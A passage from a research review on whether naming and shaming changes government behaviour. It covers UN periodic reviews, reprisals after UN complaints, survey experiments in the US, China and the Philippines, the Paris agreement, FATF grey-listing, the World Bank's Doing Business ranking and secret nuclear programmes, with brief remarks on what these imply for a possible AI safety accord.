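Since 2008 every UN member has had to submit to the Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments comment on its human rights record and make recommendations. Each review includes a public session of three and a half hours, and an official report records which recommendations the reviewed state accepts. Between April 2008 and November 2016, according to figures that Schmidt cites, governments made 57,966 recommendations in 387 reviews, or about 150 per review.

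In a 2018 study, Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten used these recommendations to compare criticism from a state's political partners with criticism from other states. Partners were less harsh, but the reviewed governments accepted their recommendations more often.

Some of that difference could arise because partners ask for less. Suppose a government accepts 90% of easy recommendations and 30% of hard ones, no matter who makes them. If its partners make 80 easy recommendations and 20 hard ones, it accepts 78 of the 100. If its rivals make 20 easy recommendations and 80 hard ones, it accepts 42. The partners seem nearly twice as persuasive, even though the government treated both groups alike. Terman and Voeten accounted for what the recommendations asked for and still found that partners had an advantage.

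Even so, accepting a recommendation is only a promise. A government can accept one to please an ally, or because it was already doing what was recommended. It can also reject criticism in public and act on part of it. In 2012 Pakistan turned down an American recommendation that it stop silencing dissent in the province of Balochistan and prosecute those responsible for torture and disappearances. But Schmidt reports that it had already issued an amnesty for Baloch rebels. It had also begun nine trials of officials for human rights violations in 2010, after many states raised impunity at its 2008 review. Its previous trials were two in 2007 and one in 2000.

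Schmidt studied how reviews affected government conduct from 2008 to 2020 by comparing states under review in a given year with states that were not. The comparison relies on the lottery that set most of the review schedule. Governments issued amnesties to political opponents in 2.4% of years without a review and about 4.4% of review years. The chance that a government would begin prosecuting its own officials rose from 13.5% to 18.2% in review years. Governments created 28 truth commissions in years without a review and one in a review year, when about seven would have been expected at the usual rate.

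Torture, political killings and overall respect for human rights did not change. Schmidt's explanation is that leaders under review choose measures that look good and are quick to carry out. A president can free prisoners with a signature, but ending torture means changing how thousands of police officers behave. A truth commission might uncover new crimes while other governments are watching.

This evidence is less vulnerable to selection bias than any of the earlier studies, but the council scheduled 56 states according to their terms as members rather than purely by lot. When Schmidt kept those states' dates fixed in a stricter test, the result for opposition amnesties remained, while the results for trials and truth commissions were less robust. The comparison also covers only short-term effects. If the prospect of regular reviews slowly improves every government's conduct, that improvement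 will not appear as a difference between states under review and states waiting their turn.

Israel's 2013 review shows how hard it is to interpret a single concession. Israel did not attend in January, the only time a state has missed its review, and other governments spent months urging it to take part. When its delegation appeared on 29 October, it announced that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Schmidt treats this as the most direct evidence that the review affects conduct. But Israel described the release as a confidence-building measure in its negotiations with the Palestinians, so the review may have influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decision to release the prisoners.

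### Reprisals against people who complain

A government can also respond to criticism by retaliating against whoever supplied the information. *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations* (Steinert and Smidt, 2025) examines complaints to the UN's Special Procedures, independent experts who investigate human rights problems. Anyone can complain to these experts, who may then send the government a letter that later becomes public. The letters usually name the victims and any organisations that spoke up for them.

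This detail is useful because a government cannot release a prisoner whom nobody identifies. But the government also learns from it which of its citizens are determined enough to approach the UN. Punishing them may deter others, and the government risks little by doing so because the UN has few means of checking what happens to complainants. Algeria's government, for example, banned one of the country's oldest human rights organisations, citing its "submission of false information" to the UN experts.

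Steinert and Smidt looked for reprisals in three ways. They first compared countries over time, from 2011 to 2022. A government may receive more letters because it has become more repressive, so they used turnover among UN experts to isolate the effect of the letters. New experts send fewer letters while they learn the job, regardless of events in any one country. By this method, each additional letter increased repression of civil society organisations by 6.5% of a standard deviation and recorded reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN by 24.3% of a standard deviation.

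The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The first estimate is about six times the estimated effect of the start of an armed conflict in the same analysis, and it is hard to believe that one letter harms civil society more than a war does. Staff turnover is also the same for every country in a given year, so the comparison depends on about a dozen years. If governments around the world happened to become more repressive when the UN had more experienced experts, the analysis would wrongly count that repression as an effect of the letters.

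The other two tests are more direct because they follow the organisations named in the letters. Staff at 66 organisations in 15 countries rated their relations with the government for each year. Many said relations had worsened after the complaint, and very few said they had improved. But most of the 485 organisations the researchers had identified did not take part, and the estimated decline was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

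For India, Steinert and Smidt searched news reports for all 70 organisations named in the letters. Reported repression of an organisation became more likely after a letter named it, by about 47% of a standard deviation in their most demanding analysis. For organisations repressed in the same year as the letter, they checked month by month and again found more repression after the letter. Journalists may have paid more attention to these groups once the UN had written about them, but the survey, which doesn't depend on journalists, also suggests that repression increased.

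Strezhnev and colleagues' objection to Hafner-Burton does not apply here. Counteraction requires a reform to undermine, but a government can punish a complainant without having reformed anything. The results are also compatible with the studies that found improvements. Steinert and Smidt accept that complaints may reduce abuse in the country as a whole even if the complainants suffer. They recommend that the UN withhold names by default, although this would make it harder to get help for particular victims.

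Schmidt found no general backlash after periodic reviews, perhaps because the public criticism in these reviews comes from other governments and rarely exposes a particular complainant. But Equatorial Guinea responded to one review by arresting local LGBT activists.

### Why the studies disagree

The researchers counted different people as critics and different changes as improvement.

| Study | Sample | Critics | Outcome | After criticism |
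|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | 145 countries, 1975–2000 | Amnesty, news magazines, UN commission | Terror and political rights | Slightly more terror; better political rights in some tests |
| Strezhnev and colleagues | Hafner-Burton's data, 1984–2001 | Amnesty | Terror and political rights | No reliable change |
| Murdie and Davis | About 130 states, 1992–2004 | Rights organisations, alone or with others | Physical integrity rights | Improvement only when others joined in |
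| *J'Accuse!* | Genocides and politicides, 1976–2008 | Campaign groups, media, international bodies | Severity of killing | Less severe |
| *Shame on You* | Seven Latin American countries, 1981–1995 | Human rights critics | Repression of later challenges | Less repression |
| Schmidt | UN members, 2008–2020 | Other governments | Trials, amnesties, truth commissions, abuses | More trials and opposition amnesties, fewer truth commissions, no change in abuses |
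| Steinert and Smidt | Countries worldwide, 2011–2022 | UN experts | Repression of civil society | More repression |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Most of the reported improvements are in outcomes that usually depend on decisions by a few leaders, such as elections, amnesties, prosecutions and massacres. Torture depends on many people whom leaders control poorly, and it rarely declines. Schmidt's results best support this distinction, because the same reviews affected amnesties and trials but not torture. Murdie and Davis's results fit it less well, because their measure of physical integrity includes torture.

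*Naming and shaming*, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's review of research on preventing mass atrocities, draws on 23 reports on subjects as different as women's rights, political prisoners and the length of civil wars. An average across such studies would be hard to interpret, because a longer prison sentence and a shorter war aren't comparable outcomes.

The critics differ as much as the outcomes do. Amnesty can't cut off aid or close a market, while a government speaking at a UN review might do either. Critics also differ in how much they reveal about their sources. A finding about Amnesty's press releases is therefore weak evidence of how governments respond to a letter from a UN expert or a complaint from an ally.

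The choice of statistical method can reverse a result. *Human Rights “Naming & Shaming” and Civil War Violence* (2012) reports that violence seemed to fall after the UN named and shamed the parties to a civil war. But the direction and significance of the results depended on whether the analysis simply looked at the following year or tried to correct for violence also attracting criticism. The paper recommends data that cover shorter periods and identify particular targets. Franklin's study of individual confrontations and the monthly Indian data come closer to this.

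Shaming may also affect how much abuse gets recorded. Hafner-Burton's terror scores come from the US State Department's annual reports, whose writers may learn about abuses from the same campaign groups that publicise them. An exposé of secret torture could therefore raise a country's score, just as fuller reporting can raise a company's incident count. Conversely, a government that switches to methods that leave no marks may appear to have improved.

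Researchers also disagree about which kind of government responds best. Cullen Hendrix and Wendy Wong, whose 2013 study Schmidt discusses, argue that shaming provokes backlash in democracies and works better against autocracies, where it tells people things their government had kept from them. Hafner-Burton found that democracies responded no better than other governments, while Steinert and Smidt found reprisals under both kinds. In Schmidt's data, reviews led to more opposition amnesties mainly where courts were weak, but they led to more prosecutions even where courts were strong. If Hendrix and Wong are right, the effect of shaming depends largely on whether citizens learn something new from the criticism and whether they resent hearing it from foreigners.

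## Do citizens side with the critics or with their government?

Foreign criticism gives leaders a reason to change course if it turns citizens against the government. If citizens rally to the government instead, leaders can win support by defying the critics. Researchers use survey experiments to study which happens, and they avoid the selection effect by choosing at random who reads the criticism.

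These experiments also let researchers vary a government's conduct, its critic and its reply independently. In real life these are linked, because a government decides how far to keep a promise, and what to say afterwards, partly by guessing how critics will respond.

### A broken climate promise

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports four US experiments about the Paris climate agreement, which depends on social pressure for enforcement. In the first, in autumn 2018, 2,884 adults read about an imagined future in which the US had joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. Depending on the version, the government then did nothing, passed laws that cut emissions by 5%, or kept its pledge. Half the respondents also read that many countries had said the US "should be ashamed of itself".

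| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% | −1 |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% | −22 |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% | −3 |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had done part of what it promised. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people who see reasons both to praise and to blame a policy are easier to persuade. Most respondents disapproved of a government that did nothing, whether or not foreigners complained, and criticism of one that had kept its word probably seemed unfair.

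Criticism from other countries could give a government more reason to make a large cut. Without criticism, a 5% cut would earn most of the available approval, and moving to a 25% cut would add only 9 points. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, a 5% cut would no longer earn most of that approval, and the same step would add about 30 points, raising approval from 42% to 73%.

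Criticism of the 5% cut reduced approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The only hint of a backlash came from Republicans who read criticism of a government that had kept its pledge. Their approval rose from 59% to 64%, which Tingley and Tomz count as little effect. Even among Republicans alone, the approval gained by keeping the pledge in full rose from 7 points to 22 when critics targeted only the broken promise.

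In January 2021 Tingley and Tomz varied who the critics were, using 2,878 new respondents and keeping the cut at 5%. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were allies, other countries or both, with no systematic difference between them. At the UN, by contrast, governments accept recommendations more readily from their partners, perhaps because they need things from them. That need matters less to a respondent judging a climate policy.

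### When criticism helps the government

Chinese citizens responded very differently to American criticism of women's rights. In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 people online in February 2016, just after the forced closure of a well-known Chinese women's legal centre. Some respondents read nothing before answering. Others first read that a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union had criticised women's rights in China and said, "The Chinese government must improve the rights of women in China."

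The American version made respondents about 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree that women's rights were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. The same words from the African Union had no effect.

Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people in public places. Many thought the United States would make such comments only to attack China. Interviewees often called the African Union hypocritical, given gender inequality in Africa, but many believed its concern was genuine. Terman blames both hypocrisy and ulterior motives for critics' loss of credibility, but these interviews suggest that suspected motives contributed more to the backlash than perceived hypocrisy did.

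At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones told everyone who had read the criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the government, not the Chinese people. The backlash disappeared. This fits Snyder's theory that people get angry when outsiders seem to condemn a whole society's practices. The evidence is weaker than the main result, though, because everyone who answered the question again had read the extra sentence, and their irritation might have faded without it.

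Criticism from a campaign group can also help a government. In *The End of Shame?*, Albek (2025) surveyed 2,194 people in the Philippines in June 2024. They read about an invented event in which police, on government orders, attacked peaceful protesters and killed two. Also reading criticism from Amnesty International raised approval of the government's handling of the protest by 7 points and support for the government by 4 points. These points are hundredths of the answer scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the American approval percentages. The increases occurred only among people who already supported the government at least moderately. Amnesty's criticism made no difference to the views of the government's opponents.

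Albek suggests that Filipinos may have seen Amnesty as a foreign threat, and that this reaction is less likely in Western countries. But in a 2022 experiment by Brian Greenhill and Dan Reiter on the UN Convention Against Torture, Americans became less critical of prison conditions after reading a campaign group's criticism, according to Albek. Americans therefore seem to have sided with foreign critics over climate policy but with their own authorities over prisons, which a simple division between Western and other countries cannot explain.

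### What the government replies

Governments usually answer serious criticism. Albek examined 20 cases of human rights shaming from 2003 to 2021, in countries as different as Australia, China and Zimbabwe. In 18 of them the government tried to justify its conduct, usually by describing the victims as a threat. China's government portrayed the Uyghurs as terrorists, and Azerbaijan's accused its opponents of organising a violent protest. The two exceptions, Honduras and Guinea, had faced comparatively little criticism.

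Most governments used more than one argument. Some said foreigners had no right to interfere, or attacked the critics' accuracy and motives. In 2016 Yahya Jammeh, president of the Gambia, called his detained opponents "slaves for the West". Foreign criticism of their treatment helped him present them as foreign agents.

Albek tested three of these replies in the Philippines by showing people Amnesty's criticism together with one of the replies. Among those who read a justification of the crackdown, approval of it was 20 points higher, and support for the government 15 points higher, than among people who read only about the event. Appeals to sovereignty and attacks on Amnesty's credibility had smaller effects. All three replies increased approval even among the government's opponents, whom Amnesty's criticism alone had not affected.

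Shaming may not account for all 20 points. Every group that read a government reply had also read Amnesty's criticism, so the experiment can't show how persuasive the reply would have been on its own. The reply clearly helped the government, but people who hear that protesters endangered the country might approve of a crackdown just as much if Amnesty had said nothing.

A government can also defend itself by denying the facts. When Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iran's morality police in 2022, the authorities said she had suffered a heart attack. Greenhill and Reiter tested only denials, according to Albek, while the Philippine experiment tested other replies. Neither study compared denial directly with justification.

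In the American climate experiments, the government lost less approval when it conceded and apologised than when it attacked its critics. Tingley and Tomz told 1,214 people that the government had responded defiantly, telling other countries not to meddle and accusing them of trying to hurt or control the US. This reduced the approval lost to criticism of a 5% cut from 22 points to 16. Another 1,160 people read that the government had admitted its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more, which reduced the loss to 8 points. Defiance helped among Republicans and Independents but backfired among Democrats.

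The apology recovered 14 of the 22 lost approval points without any further cut in emissions, so symbolic compliance can work very well on the public. It also weakens the government's incentive to cut more. A government that cut emissions by 5%, faced criticism and apologised would have about 56% approval (64 − 8). Keeping the pledge in full would then gain it 17 points, compared with about 30 if it had not apologised. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept the same apology indefinitely. Critics can test this by publicising whether the government kept its new promise.

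Governments can also answer an accusation by pointing to the critic's own wrongs, a tactic called whataboutery. In *Call Me by Your Name* (2025), Gruffydd-Jones studies how the Chinese Communist Party publicises racial discrimination in the United States. He argues that this propaganda may draw attention to human rights norms that the party normally censors. If so, whataboutery is risky for the government that uses it. But his argument concerns news of American abuses in general, so it doesn't show how well whataboutery works against a particular accusation.

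A government's reply to criticism may also influence people in the country that criticized it. *Does Defiance Work?* tested how Americans reacted when Japan or China rejected criticism of its human rights record. Defiance increased their support for Japan, an American ally, but not for China. It also reduced their support for the local people whose rights were in dispute. A friendly government may therefore weaken third-party pressure by rejecting the accusation.

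### Who hears the criticism

Experiments show people criticism they might never have seen otherwise. In China, the government influences which criticism the public sees. For *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported 228 of them. It was about twice as likely to report American pressure as pressure from other Western sources, and it almost never reported criticism from non-Western countries. In the four weeks after a diplomatic or military incident between China and the United States, it reported about five times as much American pressure as in other periods.

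The newspaper also reported only 0.4% of the criticism that gave details of specific abuses, such as the names of torture victims. After ethnic violence in Urumqi in 2009, Turkish ministers described the Chinese crackdown as genocide. Chinese state media ignored this and instead attacked French and American news coverage. Readers therefore heard mostly from the critics they were most likely to distrust, and learned little about what the government had done.

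People also choose what to read. In Gruffydd-Jones (2026), *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, 1,163 Chinese internet users first said which of three articles they would like to read: one about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, one about vaccinations for foreign students, or one about monster films. They then received either the criticism article or the film article at random, regardless of their choice. In the criticism article, the US secretary of state accused China of concealing the outbreak and failing to act against it.

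About a third chose to read the criticism, and they were less nationalistic than the others. Reading it had almost no effect on them. Among those who had chosen something else, reading it increased satisfaction with the central government by 3 points on the answer scale and with local government by 4.8. Gruffydd-Jones had instead expected nationalists to seek out the criticism and react angrily. Everyone had already seen the critical headline, so these figures measure only the added effect of the full article.

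The article did not make people think better of how China had handled COVID-19, probably because they had made up their minds after living through the pandemic for more than a year. Despite the backlash, those who had avoided the criticism also became more supportive of independent inquiries into the Chinese authorities' initial response, by 5 to 6 points. They may have become more worried about the virus, or have expected an inquiry to clear their government.

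Gruffydd-Jones concludes that campaigners who fear a backlash may do better to keep their criticism out of pro-government media, so that it reaches only people who look for it. This would probably avoid harm but might not achieve much, since the people who wanted to read the criticism didn't change their minds. It also conflicts with the usual aim of a shaming campaign, which is to reach as many people as possible.

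### Why do the results differ?

| Experiment | Respondents | Critic | Subject | Effect of criticism without a government reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tingley and Tomz | US adults | Many countries | Partly kept climate pledge | Approval of policy down 22 points |
| Gruffydd-Jones | Chinese internet users, 2016 | United States | Women's rights | Dissatisfaction down 6.6 points |
| Gruffydd-Jones | Chinese internet users, 2016 | African Union | Women's rights | No effect |
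| Gruffydd-Jones | Chinese internet users, 2021, who preferred another article | United States | COVID-19 | Satisfaction with central government up 3 points |
| Albek | Adults in the Philippines | Amnesty International | Police violence | Approval of crackdown up 7 points |

These experiments differ in country, critic, subject and wording, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between them. In China, changing the critic from a rival to a fairly neutral organisation removed the backlash. In the United States, changing the critics from allies to other countries made no clear difference, but Tingley and Tomz did not test a named rival such as China.

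The subject may matter as much as the critic. In the Paris scenario, the US had publicly promised to meet a numerical target, so respondents could see that it had fallen short without accepting a foreign standard. Climate policy may also be less tied to national pride than human rights are. The environment and security blog New Security Beat argues that leaders can make citizens doubt foreign critics' intentions on climate but will struggle to win support for defying climate norms.

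Shaming may be less useful when a country has made no commitment that it could break. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* tested support for joining a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise from other countries increased support, but shaming did not.

None of these experiments is about AI policy, and their results suggest different predictions for it. Criticism of a government that had missed its own published target for testing AI models would resemble the Paris scenario. American criticism of China's AI policy would be more like the experiment on women's rights, especially if Chinese citizens saw AI as a contest between the two countries. Researchers could test this by varying who the critic is and whether the government had made a promise.

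### Does public opinion change policy?

Even a large change in public opinion may not change what a government does. Tingley and Tomz asked about approval of a policy. They note that criticism might affect approval of particular politicians less, because voters judge politicians on many other things. Researchers also disagree about how much public opinion on climate change pressures American officials.

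Public opinion can matter in a dictatorship too. *Citizens and Condemnation* gives the example of China, where death penalty convictions fell by 75% between 2002 and 2013. Katrin Kinzelbach attributes the reforms mainly to public anger over wrongful executions. In one case, another man confessed to a murder ten years after the state had executed Nie Shubin for it. Chinese citizens were reacting to cases at home, so this is evidence that public opinion can influence the government, but not that foreign criticism can produce the same pressure.

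It is harder to judge how long the effects last, because these experiments measured opinions in the same survey that presented the criticism. Gruffydd-Jones accepts that his respondents in 2016 may have been only briefly annoyed, although many interviewees gave considered reasons for defending China's record on women's rights. People may also forget their irritation but remember the accusation, in which case criticism that first produces a backlash could still weaken support for the government a year later.

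## Does shaming help international agreements hold?

Public opinion can keep a government to its word, but other governments, banks and investors may also react when it breaks a promise. Some international agreements depend almost entirely on such reactions because they have no court or fines to enforce them. These agreements are the closest precedents for an AI accord without penalties.

### The Paris agreement

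Under the Paris climate agreement, which nearly 200 governments adopted in 2015, each government sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years. It also reports its progress, and experts review the report. Diplomats call this system pledge and review. Governments are legally required to submit targets and reports, but not to meet the targets.

The Paris Agreement's official reviewers avoid blaming anyone. Every five years, governments assess collective progress without grading individual countries, and the committee that deals with missed obligations must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Journalists and campaigners therefore have to use countries' reports to make the accusations themselves, which is difficult. Raiser's dissertation on the agreement found that the information governments had submitted so far was weak in quality and hard to compare.

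*Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists from the UN climate talks. Of these, 77% supported using national reports under the agreement to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate performance. Those who expected the largest effects tended to come from countries with strong democratic institutions, a public worried about climate change, and ambitious, credible targets, as in much of Europe. The results suggest that shaming would have the least effect in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China.

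The survey recorded what experts expected, which may differ from what governments do. Many of the respondents have spent years working on climate agreements and may be optimistic about them. A government with a worried public and a credible target would probably cut emissions without any shaming.

UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, an article about the survey, cites Europe's energy crisis as an example. When Russian gas became scarce after the invasion of Ukraine, European governments had good reason to go back to coal, but they kept emissions in line with their targets. The article suggests that international visibility and domestic pressure help explain this. The European Union also had a carbon price and binding climate laws, so fear of criticism was at most one reason among several.

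If the experts are right, shaming mainly stops committed governments from backsliding when their promises become hard to keep. That fits Tingley and Tomz's finding that criticism hurt a government most when it had kept part of its pledge.

The experts overwhelmingly wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming. Emily Carlton, who co-wrote the survey, told UC San Diego that such bodies exist to get countries to cooperate and do not single them out for blame. She said campaign groups and the media do that more effectively. So the critics governments would find most credible are the least likely to criticise them. But even a polite official review can attract attention at home. Schmidt found that Google searches for human rights topics rose in countries whose records the UN was reviewing.

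Pressure to promise more can also make an agreement less reliable. Suppose a government will cut its emissions by 20% whatever it pledges. If critics attack low targets, it may pledge 30% and miss by 10 percentage points, which adds a broken promise to the agreement without reducing emissions any further. *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) warns that if this happened widely, governments could lose confidence in the agreement.

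A government that no longer wants to be criticized can leave the agreement. The United States left the Paris agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Formal penalties don't prevent withdrawal either. Canada pulled out of the earlier Kyoto Protocol, which had binding targets, when it was on course to miss its target.

### How banks can turn a label into a cost

Shaming can hurt a government more if businesses act on it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. About once a decade, experts review each country's laws and visit to see how they work in practice. A country with serious gaps that promises to fix them goes on what bankers call the grey list. FATF reserves its blacklist for worse cases, and it has called for full financial countermeasures only against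 Iran and North Korea.

FATF cannot impose sanctions itself. It relies on banks, as *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022) explains. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that this can work when the body issuing the list is a credible judge and the listed countries compete for capital.

A bank with customers in a listed country has to spend more on checking their transactions, and it may get into trouble with its own regulator if it misses something. It may therefore charge more, delay payments or refuse to lend. Local firms then have a reason to press their government for reform, as industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines did because they feared the list. This is an unusually pure case of third-party pressure, because the bank acts only to protect itself and needs no opinion about the country's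 conduct.

Researchers disagree about how much money leaves a country when FATF lists it. Morse estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 14%. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated the analysis and questioned the result. Because of missing data, Morse's estimate used only 10 of the 47 listed countries. A simpler comparison that includes all 47, and 88 countries that FATF never listed, found a fall of under 3%, which could easily be due to chance. One explanation is that banks already consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so they learn little from FATF's label.

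*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, which uses the exact timing of FATF's announcements, supports Morse. It finds that grey-listing reduced inflows of money by 1.3% to 2.6% of a country's quarterly GDP, and that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow came back after the country left the list. This partial recovery weakens a country's reason to comply with FATF's demands.

The list may influence governments even if the smaller estimates are right, because governments decide whether to reform based on what they expect to lose, and they can overestimate that. One official said that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds "like a gun to the head". But if governments are overestimating the loss, the threat may stop working once enough listed countries notice that their banks are doing fine.

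There is stronger evidence that the list produced laws than that it stopped dirty money. Almost every country has committed to FATF's standards, but compliance lags. When the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as bank customers with suspicious profiles, many banks were willing to serve them, including banks in the rich countries that promote the rules. Listing also harms people who had no part in the offence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that donors and banks may treat a whole grey-listed country as high-risk and suddenly slow or stop payments, including money for civil society groups.

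### The rise and fall of a ranking

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index had even less formal authority. It scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a firm could register, obtain permits and so on. No treaty obliged governments to improve their scores, and the Bank had no mandate over their business rules. In 2006 the Bank began to rank every country it covered, because its staff thought a single rank would be easy to understand and would therefore put pressure on governments to reform.

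Governments took the ranking seriously. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, examined 51 news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries about the index. In half of those countries, an official had publicly promised to reach a particular rank. More than 50 governments had committees that used the index to plan reforms. These governments averaged 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 for other governments. Governments with committees were probably keener on reform to begin with, but they also climbed about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others. That suggests they chose reforms for their effect on the score.

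The ranking's effect on business rules in general was modest. After 2006 the cost of starting a business fell by about 5% more than the existing trend predicted, and the number of procedures by about 2% more. Neither result was statistically strong, and the researchers found no clear change in waiting times or the minimum capital required of new firms. The Bank ranked every country at once, which left no unranked group for comparison. It had also been publishing the underlying scores for several years, so some governments may have responded before the full ranking appeared.

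Doshi and colleagues tested whether a rank could influence investors by describing an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals. Some read that it ranked 30th, some that it ranked 130th, and some saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the bad rank were about 1.1 points less willing to recommend investing than those who saw the good one. They were also about 1 point less willing than those who saw no rank, though adjusting for the investors' backgrounds shrank this gap to 0.6 points. The good rank made almost no difference compared with no rank, so the index's effect in this experiment came mainly from the bad rank. Investors making real decisions know far more about a country than these participants did, so a rank would probably influence them less.

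In India, Narendra Modi made the ranking part of his election campaign and then promised to raise the country from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. His government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, and ranked India's states against each other. India later climbed 30 places in one year and entered the top 100. Modi's opponent Rahul Gandhi replied that the government was listening to foreigners and should ask Indians whether business had become any easier.

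Gandhi had a point about the index. It mostly scored laws as written, and its scores were largely unrelated to the experiences firms reported in surveys. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by changing its rules, even if its officials did not follow them.

The Bank's own conduct eventually discredited the index. In January 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the rankings to hurt Chile's socialist government, then withdrew the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, doubted there had been a conspiracy but did not find the numbers credible. In 2020 the Bank suspended the index after finding irregularities in its data. An outside law firm then concluded that staff, under pressure from senior leaders, had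 changed China's data so that the country ranked 78th instead of 85th. When they did so, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The Bank abolished the index in September 2021.

The Doing Business index had influence because governments cared about their rank, which also gave them a motive to pressure the people who calculated it. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* shows that several other well-known indexes used its data, so the damage also spread beyond the Bank. An organisation that ranks governments on AI safety will be more credible if it doesn't depend on those governments for money.

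### When exposing cheats encourages more cheating

The main risk to an agreement discussed so far is that the target ignores the criticism. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes another risk, that publicity about one country's violation leads other countries to break the rules too.

There are two ways that publicizing violations can lead other governments to break the rules. Governments that learn that cheating is common may conclude that nobody will think much worse of them if they cheat too, which Carnegie and Carson call the pessimism mechanism. Under the threat mechanism, a government breaks the rules to protect itself, for example by building a nuclear bomb because its neighbour has one. This matters little in human rights, because one country's torture rarely endangers another. It matters much more in arms control, and could matter for AI if a country that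 skipped safety tests gained a military or commercial lead.

A simplified version of their model shows when publicity does harm. Suppose a government gains V by keeping the rule and G by breaking it. If its neighbour has already broken the rule, breaking it too brings an extra security benefit, T. The government doesn't know what the neighbour has done, but puts the probability of a violation at p. It keeps the rule if

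V > G + pT.

Suppose V is 5, G is 3 and T is 4. If the government thinks there is a 25% chance that its neighbour has cheated, the right-hand side is 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, which is less than V, so it keeps the rule. Proof of the violation raises p to 1 and the right-hand side to 7, so the government cheats too. An ally that knew about the neighbour's violation could have prevented this by keeping quiet. The pessimism mechanism would instead lower V.

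Publicity is still the better choice if it makes the neighbour stop, because p then falls to zero. Publicity is also safe if other governments would keep the rule anyway. Concealment makes sense only when the violator will not stop and other governments are likely to break the rule too.

Carnegie and Carson tested this prediction on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes that the United States knew about. They used declassified documents to establish what American officials expected to happen, then checked whether those officials shared or hid what they knew.

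| What US officials expected | Other countries unlikely to follow | Other countries likely to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Violator would give way | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Violator would not give way | Publicised: Brazil, Argentina | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

Israel is the clearest case of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection, and that other countries would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret.

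The United States took the opposite approach when it discovered South Korea's programme in 1975. South Korea depended on American trade, loans and military protection, so American officials expected it to back down. They alerted other governments, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. The threats were probably the main reason, and Carnegie and Carson count quiet warnings to other governments as publicity, so this is weak evidence for public shaming in particular.

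American pressure on Brazil backfired. It made Brazil and Argentina so angry that they began to cooperate on nuclear technology, although it did not start an arms race. Both countries dismantled the military side of their programmes around 1990 for other reasons.

The documents are good evidence that officials feared the effects of publicity, but the officials may have been wrong. In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that the American government assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. Israel did not confirm the report, so governments could go on pretending not to know. But the leak did not set off the cascade that officials feared, and Egypt, Japan, Sweden and West Germany, which were all seen as proliferation risks at the time, never built nuclear weapons. Officials also misjudged North Korea, which they had expected to give way but which tested a bomb in 2006.

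Secrecy does harm even when nobody is cheating. If governments know that the United States sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and p rises for every country. In the example above, the government breaks the rule once it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its neighbour has cheated. This danger is real because hidden violations can be discovered. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found out how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, and governments then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, stronger powers. Carnegie and Carson think they probably did so partly because they feared that the United States would conceal more violations.

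Concealing a violation is therefore easiest to defend when it is a single case that nobody can reverse, the agreement is new, and few others know about the violation. Concealment becomes harder to justify as more people find out or as the same government hides more cases. Most campaigners don't face this choice, because they lack secret intelligence and usually publicise conduct that rivals could discover themselves.

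### The hacking pledge between the United States and China

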